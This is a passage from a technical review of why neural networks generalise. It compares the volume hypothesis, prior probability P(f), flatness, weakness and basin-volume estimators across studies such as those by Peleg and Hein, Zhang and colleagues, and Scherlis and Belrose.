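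Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar accuracies to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens and tested them on 2,008 others. With every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the random weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect the labels that a ReLU network predicts.

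The scale matters for SGD because large weights produce large scores. If the score for the correct class exceeds the other by s, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score has size 1/(1 + e^s), which is 0.27 for s = 1 and about 2 × 10^−9 for s = 20. A network with large starting weights therefore almost stops learning once it labels every training example correctly, even if some are still close to the boundary between the classes.

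Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found, all of which already made no training errors. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, removing about 70% of the remaining errors. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis in this setting, because SGD moved from typical fitting networks to much better ones. The prior still accounts for much of this accuracy, since a labelling chosen uniformly from those that fit the training data would be right on only half the test points, compared with 82.5% for the random networks.

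The Gaussian-process results contradict this less sharply than they seem to. For squared loss, Mingard and colleagues required outputs close to 1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the correct sign. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the test output has a 98% probability of being positive if we know the training output is exactly 1, but 86% if we know only that it is positive. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a strong correlation when they approximated the posterior that requires only correct labels. Another difference is that they used 10,000 training images instead of 16.

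### Does a wider network contain more good solutions?

To be fair to both methods, Chiang and colleagues had compared networks with similar training loss. The loss of a ReLU network depends on the scale of its weights, so they first divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Among networks with similar normalised loss, guess and check did better with wider networks, and they concluded that width enlarges the volume of good solutions.

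Peleg and Hein object that this normalisation depends on width. A layer that passes on k inputs unchanged has a Frobenius norm of √k, even though it magnifies nothing, so dividing by the norm shrinks the scores more in a wide network than in a narrow one. They instead divided by the steepest slope they could find in the network's score at the training and test images. Within a band of loss normalised this way, guess and check did worse as width increased.

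Averaging accuracy over all the networks that fit the data avoids having to choose a normalisation. Peleg and Hein measured this average for convolutional networks with 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, and for other architectures and image classes. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. With guess and check, accuracy stayed nearly constant as width increased, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random draw fitted the data also hardly changed. Greater width therefore improved the networks that SGD found without noticeably improving the typical network that fits the data.

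Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check consistently worse and made SGD either worse or about the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture because depth affected both methods, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

Most of these tests used at most 32 training images, though Peleg and Hein confirmed the trends for width and depth with 128 images of zeros and sevens. If the prior gave every labelling equal probability, a random draw would fit 128 two-class examples with probability 3 × 10^−39. Guess and check was therefore feasible only because random networks are strongly biased towards labellings like the true one.

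### Measuring volume with the Wang–Landau algorithm

Guess and check discards nearly every network it draws. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists invented to count the states of a system at each energy, can estimate the volume of rare networks without waiting to draw them by chance. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Each pair (A, Q) is a cell in a table, and the algorithm starts by setting g = 1 in every cell and a factor f to e, about 2.718. It then takes a random walk through the weight settings:

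1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′ of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, stay at the old one.
3. Multiply g by f in the cell for the current network, and add one to a count of visits to that cell.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the cells, reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
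5. Stop when ln f is at most 2^−17.

Common cells receive many visits at first, so their estimated g grows and the walk becomes less likely to return to them. If one cell contains a million times as many networks as another, the walk visits both equally often only when the estimate of g for the first is a million times that for the second. Equal visits therefore show that the estimates have the right proportions. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping parts of the table, with occasional exchanges between them. The longest run still took 645 hours.

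*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had earlier applied the method to networks with continuous weights. Entropy is the physicists' term for the logarithm of a volume. The total volume is infinite unless the weights are limited, so every weight was kept between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer. The networks had to tell apart two interlocking spirals, given 20 points from each. At the same training loss, the volume-weighted average test accuracy was 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam.

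Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to larger problems. For every task in the table except the spirals, they used an existing version of the algorithm in which gradients help to move all the weights at once. They compared the highest-volume networks with networks trained by SGD to the same loss:

| Task | Training examples | Trainable parameters | Highest-volume networks compared with SGD |
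|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | better |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | generally better |
| Properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | slightly better or similar |

The polymer network was a small addition to a pretrained language model whose own weights stayed fixed. High-volume networks also had a strong advantage in a test using a ten-layer ResNet trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. To check the method, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary physics simulation of the MNIST network at low temperature. The network's test accuracy slowly rose to the value the volume calculation had predicted.

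Typical low-loss networks generalised well in these experiments, which supports the volume hypothesis's claim about volume. The results also suggest that SGD can do worse than an unbiased choice among low-loss networks. But many of the networks were very narrow, and the advantage of random sampling over SGD shrank as width increased. It disappeared at 1,000 units per layer on a regression version of the spiral task, and the other tasks showed a similar trend. Peleg and Hein also found that greater width favoured gradient training over random sampling, although they reached the opposite conclusion about which was better overall.

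### More data and a smaller gap

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. To test this, they trained ten-class networks with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights on 30, 300 or 600 images. For random sampling, they took the test accuracy with the highest volume among networks that made no training errors. They compared this with the accuracy of a gradient method that updates real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the network's output.

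The table gives the test accuracy of random sampling in per cent. The gap is how many percentage points higher the accuracy was with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step.

| Data and network | Random, 30 images | Gap | Random, 300 images | Gap | Random, 600 images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 30.2 | 66.6 | 16.6 | 75.0 | 13.5 |
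| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 8.3 | 72.9 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 28.6 | 68.7 | 15.4 | 77.1 | 11.9 |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7 | 27.1 | 62.1 | 14.4 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 21.2 | 61.5 | 11.3 | 65.6 | 5.4 |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4 | 27.8 | 62.0 | 15.5 | 68.1 | 11.5 |

Every gap was much smaller at 600 images than at 30. The test accuracies of random networks that fit the data also became more concentrated around the most common value. This agrees with the closer match that Mingard and colleagues found with larger training sets.

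But the gap did not shrink steadily. For the deeper MNIST network, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With mini-batches instead of full batches, the gap grew between those sizes in three of the six rows, though these increases were small compared with the variation between runs.

A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods improve. With 30 images, gradient descent made 42% fewer errors than random sampling on the base MNIST network; with 600, it made 54% fewer. Its relative advantage also grew on the other two MNIST networks but shrank on all three FashionMNIST networks. The experiment does not show that the gap would disappear with enough data.

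Data size doesn't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree either. Yang and colleagues used 40 training points, only eight more than Peleg and Hein, yet found a large advantage for high-volume networks. Forty points cover a spiral in the plane much better than 32 images cover the possible handwritten digits, so task difficulty probably matters too. Pakman and colleagues point out that binary networks of this size differ from the continuous networks people normally train.

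### What theory predicts for width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the learner must recover a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible if the matrix has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second begins with 2, the missing entry must be 4.

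The learned matrix is a product of d weight matrices, with an optional activation function between them, so d corresponds to depth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for tanh, sine or no activation, guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider. As the width goes to infinity, it predicts the unmeasured part of the matrix no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, any advantage over the random draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

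This is because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent normal variables. The missing entry in the example then has the same distribution whatever the other three entries are, so fitting those three does not help to predict it. An earlier theorem shows that, with two layers, no activation function and suitable measurements, gradient descent from small random weights recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches one as width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe they are the first to prove that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in some case.

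The failure depends on the task as well as the width. Mingard and colleagues used the same kind of infinite-width limit and got good predictions, because the outputs for similar images are correlated even in an infinitely wide network. The matrix factorisation test uses only directions orthogonal to the training measurements, where the limiting prior has no correlations that would help prediction.

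Depth has the opposite effect in matrix factorisation. If the target has rank one, the network has no activation function and the product of its weight matrices always has length one, the probability that guess and check fails falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. Multiplying many random matrices makes one direction dominate. If each layer multiplied the ratio between the largest and second-largest stretching factors by 1.5, ten layers would multiply it by about 58, and the product would be nearly a rank-one matrix. Almost any draw that fits suitable measurements must then be close to the target.

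Alexander and colleagues observed both trends in experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements. But the depth result relies on a target that matches the prior, because a bias towards rank one would hurt if the true matrix had many independent rows. The width theorem also fixes how closely the network must fit the data, so it does not rule out that a stricter fit would help.

In neural networks, the evidence on these trends is mixed. On the spiral task, Zhang found that the typical fitting network got better with depth and worse with width, as in matrix factorisation. Peleg and Hein found that greater depth made performance worse and width made little difference. In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, the wider network did slightly better than the base network under random sampling.

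### Large networks that contain small ones

Another line of theory identifies tasks on which random sampling must succeed. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Buzaglo and colleagues about data that a narrow "teacher" network can label perfectly. A wider network can compute the same function by containing a copy of the teacher, and many of its remaining weights can then take any value. Because so many settings of the weights compute the teacher's function, that function has a large prior mass, even though the prior does not explicitly favour it.

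The saving can be estimated by counting weights. Suppose the large network has D layers of W units and the teacher has w units per layer. One way to build the copy is to give each extra unit a strongly negative bias and nearly zero weights from the teacher's units, so that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of the extra units then have no effect. Only about wWD weights need particular values, out of about W²D in total. If each weight can take q values, ln 1/P(f) is at most about wWD ln q, and the weighted Occam bound gives a test error of at most roughly

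wWD ln q / n

for n training examples. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and q = 16, the network has about 10 million weights, of which 100,000 are constrained. The bound drops below 1 at about 280,000 examples, instead of the 28 million that counting every weight would require.

This argument fails for continuous weights, because an exact copy of the teacher has zero volume. Madhow and Wang solved the problem by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. The interval's width depends on how sensitive the teacher is to changes in its weights, which adds a factor of up to the teacher's depth to the bound. They also allowed a fraction ε of the training labels to be wrong. A random network that fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, then has an error of at most about Wε on the true rule, ignoring other factors such as the teacher's depth. Because of the factor W, the guarantee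 is useful only when very few labels are wrong.

The bound also grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed number of examples it becomes vacuous as the network gets wider. It is therefore compatible with Alexander and colleagues' proof that random sampling fails in the limit of infinite width. Both results are consistent with Peleg and Hein's observation that gradient descent becomes more important as width increases.

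### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. They write that volume, as a foundation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a function generalises depends on the labels of unseen examples, and many rules for those labels fit the same training set. If the true rule is replaced by another that fits the training set, every function keeps the same volume, but different functions now generalise well. Five-bit parity, on which networks did worse than guessing, is an example of such a rule. Large volume helps only when the prior favours functions that resemble the true rule, and simplicity bias is a proposal about which functions the prior favours.

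The objection is right about where good solutions come from, but the volume hypothesis also implies that replacing SGD with random sampling should make little difference. That does not follow from simplicity bias alone, because a network could be strongly biased towards simple functions and still benefit from an optimiser that chooses the better ones among those that fit. This happened in Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images, where random sampling did far better than chance and SGD did far better still.

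## Prior probability against flatness on MNIST and CIFAR-10

P(f) can also serve as a complexity measure for a single trained network, as an alternative to flatness. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) computed both measures for the same image classifiers in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. The weighted Occam bound gave them a reason to expect P(f) to predict generalisation well, but an upper bound on the error doesn't establish whether the actual error varies with ln P(f).

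### Attack sets

Networks trained in the usual way on the same data tend to have similar test errors, so there is little variation for a measure to predict. To create larger differences, Zhang and colleagues added an attack set, made up of extra images with wrong labels, to the true training set S. A network that fits both makes no errors on S but has also learned the wrong labels, so it does worse on test images. They varied the size of the attack set from zero to the size of S. The evidence P(S) is the same for all these networks because S does not change, so it cannot predict which of them generalise well.

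On MNIST, the networks separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 500 training images and 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, they separated cars from cats, with 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units learned both tasks, and ResNet-50 learned the CIFAR-10 task.

Zhang and colleagues defined flatness as the reciprocal of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measure and computed it as soon as a network made no training errors. For P(f), they listed the network's labels for every image in S and the test set (1,500 labels for MNIST), then used a Gaussian process to estimate the probability that an infinitely wide random network would produce exactly that list. ResNet-50 has no convenient formula for the covariances this requires, so they estimated them from randomly initialised copies of the network.

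### How the two measures performed

For the seven-input Boolean functions, flatness and P(f) largely agreed. Zhang and colleagues estimated P(f) from 10^8 random draws and compared it with flatness for the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often. The constant functions had the highest values of both. Most of the 1,000 gave the same output for nearly every input, so the agreement mainly concerns very simple functions. The comparison also doesn't test generalisation directly, because the networks were trained on all 128 inputs.

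On images, test error rose steadily as log P(f) fell, with little scatter. Flatness also tended to fall as test error rose, but much less consistently. Changing the optimiser then separated the two measures:

| Training method | Network and data | Does flatness track test error? | Does log P(f) track test error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Fully connected, both tasks | loosely | closely |
| SGD | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | loosely | closely |
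| Full-batch gradient descent | Fully connected, MNIST | loosely | closely |
| Adam | Fully connected, both tasks | no | closely |
| Entropy-SGD | Fully connected, MNIST | no | closely |
| Adagrad, RMSProp or SGD with momentum | Fully connected, MNIST | no | closely |
| Adam | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | loosely | closely |

The result for Entropy-SGD is surprising because this optimiser adds a term to the training objective that rewards flatness. Its networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but their flatness no longer correlated with test error. Two other measures of flatness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the product of its 50 largest eigenvalues, also stopped correlating with test error under Adam. Zhang and colleagues don't know why the optimiser matters so much. Gradient noise doesn't seem to be the reason, since full-batch gradient descent has none and gave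 results similar to those of SGD.

The ResNet-50 result suggests that the failure also depends on the architecture or the data. But it was difficult to fit more than 2,500 wrongly labelled images when training ResNet-50 with Adam, so that comparison covers a narrower range of test errors.

### Sharpness changes while the function stays the same

Zhang and colleagues also tracked log P(f) and sharpness while training the small MNIST network without an attack set. The network reached zero training error at epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and training continued for another 1,000 epochs. Log P(f) fell until epoch 140, because random networks usually compute common functions and fitting the data requires a rarer one. A large P(f) is therefore a sign of good generalisation only among functions that already fit S. After epoch 140, log P(f) stayed constant, but sharpness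 continued to fall as the cross-entropy loss declined.

At epoch 639, they multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by the same number. Sharpness rose abruptly, then fell quickly as training continued. The rescaling itself could not change P(f), but the steep gradients it created made the next SGD steps so large that the network began to make training errors. Log P(f) rose briefly, probably because a large random jump is more likely to land on a common function. The network soon returned to almost the same function as before. In another run with a factor of 5.0, sharpness again rose and fell, but the network made no training errors.

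The two-weight network abx partly shows why a slightly larger factor could matter. Rescaling the weights (1, 1) by 5.9 gives a curvature of 34.8, and rescaling them by 5.0 gives 25.0. At a learning rate η of 0.07, gradient descent is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η, or 28.6, so it overshoots only after the larger rescaling. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Large errors therefore bring the two weights closer in size, until the curvature is low enough for training to settle. The example does not explain why sharpness also fell quickly after the smaller rescaling.

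Zhang and colleagues conclude that rescaling puts a network in an "unnatural" part of parameter space. This partly supports the reply to Dinh and colleagues that training does not produce extreme rescalings. But the steady fall in sharpness after epoch 140 happened in ordinary training, without rescaling. Sharpness is therefore comparable between networks only if they have trained for a similar time after reaching zero error.

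### A local sign of a global volume

Zhang and colleagues interpret flatness as an imperfect local sign of P(f). The loss is usually flatter around a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space, but the curvature can vary greatly within that volume. They cite earlier work that found both flat and sharp regions inside a single basin.

They also expect SGD to reach large volumes more often. If P(f) varies over many orders of magnitude, the number of starting points that lead to f should vary roughly with it. They compare this to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution, in which common variants can spread before rarer, fitter ones appear.

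An earlier conjecture linked flatness to volume, proposing that good solutions are flatter because their basins of attraction are much larger. Valle Pérez and colleagues objected that this still doesn't explain why basins differ so much in size, which they attribute to simplicity bias.

### Why log P(f) had an advantage

The close correlation between log P(f) and test error is less surprising once we write P(f) as a product:

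P(f) = P(S) × P(f's test labels | S).

P(S) is the same for every network in the comparison, so P(f) varies only through the second factor. This is the probability that a Gaussian process conditioned on S, without the attack set, assigns to the trained network's labels for the test images. Log P(f) therefore measures how well the network agrees with a classifier that has never seen the wrong labels.

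Suppose that this other classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of the 1,000 test images, independently. For a network that makes k test errors, the logarithm of the second factor is

1,000 ln 0.9 − k ln 9 ≈ −105 − 2.2k.

Log P(f) then falls in a straight line as errors increase. Any reasonably accurate probabilistic classifier trained only on S would give a similar line. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the infinite-width prior suits these images, which was not guaranteed, but weaker evidence that large volume makes the trained networks generalise.

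The comparison was also uneven because log P(f) used the network's predictions on the test images, while sharpness used only the training loss. Neither measure used the true test labels. The estimate of P(f) depends only on the predicted labels, so two optimisers that find the same function always get the same score.

The weighted Occam bound does not explain the correlation either. In the example, ln 1/P(f) is at least 325 for a network with 100 test errors, so with 500 training images the bound is at least 0.65, but the true error is 0.10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no tight bound for individual functions and that their main result still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

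### Beyond attack sets

Jiang and colleagues' warning about random labels also applies to attack sets, because training on S alone would almost never produce most of the functions in this experiment. But Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why networks generalise at all, and distinguishing these functions from good ones is relevant to that question. They point out that Jiang and colleagues instead varied training settings, and so mostly studied how to improve networks that already generalise.

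Among well-trained networks, log P(f) could rank test error badly even if the Gaussian process is accurate. An error on a test image whose correct label has probability 0.99 lowers log P(f) by 4.6, while an error on an image whose correct label has probability 0.6 lowers it by 0.4, so ten errors like the second lower it less than one like the first. With attack sets, the number of errors varies so much that these differences hardly matter. But for two networks with 2% and 3% error, the difference in log P(f) could depend more on which images they get wrong than on how many.

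The estimate of P(f) is also uncertain. It assumes infinitely wide layers, but the fully connected network had only 40 units per layer, and Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations don't directly apply to finite, practical networks. Even for infinitely wide networks, the probability of a list of labels has no exact formula, so a second approximation is needed. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of images. The largest test used 10,000 MNIST images, and the correlation between log P(f) and test error was, if anything, stronger there.

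Flatness might have done better with a different measure. Zhang and colleagues note that the best measure from Jiang and colleagues, which adjusts for weight size, isn't directly comparable with their own. But other flatness measures also failed in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar, 2024), which varied regularisation instead of adding wrong labels. None correlated positively with generalisation or calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and the correlation was often the reverse of what earlier work had claimed.

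This also challenges the volume account. If sharpness is a sign of small volume, the sharper but more accurate networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues later trained with data augmentation should have a lower P(f) than their baseline. This could be so because augmentation adds information that neither S nor the prior contains, such as that a cropped cat is still a cat. Or sharpness may be a poor sign of volume here, and P(f) may be higher. Computing P(f) for networks trained with and without augmentation would help decide between these explanations.

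Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, instead interpret sharpness as a measure of how much a network compresses its internal representations. They argue that this could explain the conflicting results, because compression does not necessarily improve generalisation.

### Weakness, a volume of another kind

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes a measure that also counts possibilities, but not parameter settings. Bennett treats a hypothesis as a set of facts written in a fixed, finite vocabulary. A completion of the hypothesis is any permitted statement that contains all its facts, and its weakness is the number of its completions. A weak hypothesis rules out little. In one example, a hypothesis with one fact has two completions and one with two facts has four, so the longer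 hypothesis is weaker.

The 2023 experiments used binary arithmetic, not neural networks. With 14 of the 16 possible examples of an addition task, the weakest hypothesis that fitted them recovered the whole task in 68% of trials, while the shortest did so in 24%. With six examples, the rates were 11% and 10%.

Like P(f), weakness is unaffected by rescaling, but it depends on the choice of vocabulary instead of the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is subjective because a rich enough vocabulary can express any hypothesis as a single fact. On this view, simple hypotheses generalise well only when the vocabulary gives weak hypotheses short forms. But completions are also statements in the vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary can change weakness too.

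Bennett's 2023 proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A weaker hypothesis, which leaves more outcomes open, is then compatible with more tasks. But the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no image classifier beats guessing under this assumption, so the proof doesn't explain why classifiers succeed on real images. The prior P(f) is useful because real tasks are not equally likely and the prior happens to suit them.

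*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) tested weakness on 100 networks with identical architecture and training. On MNIST, weakness had a correlation of 0.374 with generalisation, sharpness had one of −0.226, and simplicity had no detectable correlation. On FashionMNIST, the correlation for weakness was 0.384. This is a harder test than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because these networks were much more alike than those made with attack sets. But the correlations are modest, and on MNIST weakness accounts for only about 14% of the variation in generalisation. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for the size of the sharpness correlation. These overlap considerably, so the MNIST result is limited evidence that weakness is the better predictor.

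The negative sign for sharpness is also what supporters of flatness would predict, since it means that sharper networks generalised worse.

Bennett also uses batch size to argue against flatness. The difference in MNIST accuracy between large and small batches shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000, and Bennett concludes that something whose predictive power depends on the amount of data can't be a cause. That standard is too strict. When there is enough data to remove nearly all errors, any preference among fitting functions makes less difference to accuracy. The prior also matters less with more data, because the weighted Occam bound divides ln 1/P(f) by the number of training examples.

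## Measuring the volume around one trained network

Estimating P(f) directly is practical only for very small networks, or for larger ones if we treat their layers as infinitely wide. An approach that needs less compute starts from one trained network and measures how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. The region of weight space where the network behaves similarly is called its basin. We can measure a basin by repeatedly evaluating the network with altered weights, without further training, so the method is feasible for networks with millions of parameters.

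### Basins and functions

One function can have many basins. In a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, reordering the units alone gives (40!)², or about 7 × 10^95, equivalent arrangements of the weights. This number is the same for almost every network with that architecture, so it cancels when we compare two of them. But a function can also have basins that no symmetry connects, and some functions may have more of these than others.

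A basin, defined as the region where the training loss is below some cutoff, can also contain many functions, because two networks inside it may give different outputs for the same test images. Its volume is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on P(f). Pakman and colleagues likewise distinguish basin studies from tests of the volume hypothesis, which concerns all the weights that fit the training data.

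It is also unclear where a basin ends. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites studies that found simple low-loss paths between separately trained networks, which suggests that many apparent basins are parts of one connected region. The estimators below avoid this problem by counting only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. These points form a star domain.

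### The distance to the edge

The basic method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They moved the weights of a trained network in a random direction until the training loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance r. After repeating this for 3,000 directions, they estimated the volume as

V = ω_n × (average of r^n),

where n is the number of parameters and ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

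Huang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with poisoned ones, which they had also trained to mislabel a separate set of images. On SVHN, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. The ordinary networks' basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the poisoned networks' basins. Huang and colleagues conclude that training avoids bad solutions because those solutions occupy so little space.

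The basins differ much less in width than in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. A small error in measuring r therefore produces an enormous error in V.

Huang and colleagues also tested the prediction that, if training favours large basins, it should fail when the right answer has a small one. They gave networks a problem in which the correct boundary was a circle between two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Networks consistently found the circle when the gap was wide, but when it was narrow they drew irregular boundaries that picked out individual points of one class. This supports the volume account, though a narrow gap may also make the circle harder for gradient descent to find. Mason-Williams and colleagues' networks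 separated two concentric circles perfectly at every spacing, so the failure isn't general.

### Why one direction decides the estimate

Raising r to the power n gives the longest radius far more influence than the others, even if 499 of 500 directions have a radius of 1 and the last has a radius of 1.01.

| Parameters n | 1.01^n | Share of the estimate from the longest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
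| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | about 10^432 | almost 100% |

For a network of realistic size, the estimate is therefore essentially the longest sampled radius raised to the power n, divided by the number of directions.

Even the longest radius in the sample is usually much too short. For example, a basin in 1,000 dimensions might extend a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 0.1, the geometric mean. But a random direction has a component along every axis, including the narrow ones, so it leaves the basin at a distance of about 0.014. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 7^1,000, or about 850 orders of magnitude. The method would give the right answer if averaged over enough directions, because a few extremely rare ones have much larger radii, but no feasible sample would include them.

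Another problem is that rescaling changes a basin's volume. The rescaling that cut Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count by 77,400 would multiply the volume by 2^77,400, or about 10^23,300, which is more than the minimum difference Huang and colleagues reported between good and bad networks. They leave open how to define volume so that rescaling doesn't affect it.

### Weighting by the starting distribution

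Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, changed the method in three ways.

First, they defined the region by the trained network's outputs instead of its training loss. The region contains weights whose predicted probabilities differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over a set of inputs. All the networks in it behave almost identically on those inputs, so the region comes closer to representing a single function than a low-loss basin does.

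Second, they weighted volume by the density of the random starting weights. Some directions have no effect at all. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could grow without limit and the unweighted volume was infinite. For a direction u from the trained weights w\*, Scherlis and Belrose therefore replaced r^n with a quantity proportional to

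∫ p(w\* + su) s^(n − 1) ds, from s = 0 to s = r,

where p is the starting density. The result, which they call the local volume, is the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region.

Third, they sampled long directions more often. They multiplied each random direction by a matrix that stretches it towards the flatter axes, then corrected the average for this uneven sampling. In the 1,000-dimensional example, multiplying the long axes by 10 and the short ones by 0.1 would make every sample give the exact volume. For real networks, they built the matrix from estimates of the curvature along each weight, taken for example from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. On a network with 4,810 parameters, sampling with these matrices gave much larger volumes than uniform sampling did, but using the full Hessian surprisingly hardly helped.

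A larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. The estimator is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. No similar bound limits how far it can fall short, so each estimate is in effect a lower bound.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight at full precision. Either the true local volume is much larger than the estimate, or the starting distribution is a poor prior for trained weights, or both.

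### Poisoned networks and training time

Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary and a poisoned version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume under both sampling methods. The difference also appeared on the clean training images, which both networks classified well, so the measurement detected poor generalisation without using wrongly labelled examples. But in one run with uniform sampling, a single unusually long direction determined the whole estimate for the ordinary network.

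Pythia's local volume dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. This fits the description-length interpretation, since a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. A large local volume can therefore indicate that a network has learned very little. For much of its training, the poisoned ConvNeXt had a larger local volume than the ordinary one, because the conflicting labels slowed its learning. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's errors on new images began to rise sharply.

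Unlike P(f), local volume also depends on where training stops. For example, the network abx has two weights, a and b. With standard normal weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the straight-line region around (a, b) = (1, 1) has more than 100,000 times the probability of the one around (10, 0.1), although both settings of the weights compute the same function.

Another reason for doubt is that Pythia's local volume changed roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would for an ordinary bowl. Estimates of the learning coefficient, the exponent that describes this scaling, are normally much lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their definition of the region or the weighting explains the difference. The sampling could also be responsible. Almost every random direction has some component along a steep axis, which makes the radius shrink as the square root of the cutoff, however many other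 axes are flat.

Even a perfect estimate of local volume would give only part of the probability that training finds a region. For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write

ln(chance of A / chance of B) = ln(prior mass of A / prior mass of B) + ln(average density in A / average density in B),

where the density is how much more likely training is to end at a point than a random draw is to land there. The volume account requires the first term to be larger than the second. Their experiments measure only the first, and in millions of dimensions the second could be enormous too. They suggest measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to each result, which would test the account directly.

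Later work gave less encouraging results. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, found that larger weights and extra layers did not reduce local volume in untrained networks, although they should have produced more complex functions and so smaller volumes. Networks learning modular addition had similar local volumes whether they used ReLU or GELU, a smoother activation function, but more of the GELU networks went on to generalise. The group also found that local volume was worse than other methods at detecting unusual model behaviour, and does not plan to pursue local volume further.

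### Better networks in smaller basins

Poisoned networks generalise worse than ordinary ones, and they have also had to fit more examples. Either difference could make their basins smaller. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) separated the two in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by adding correctly labelled examples instead of poisoned ones.

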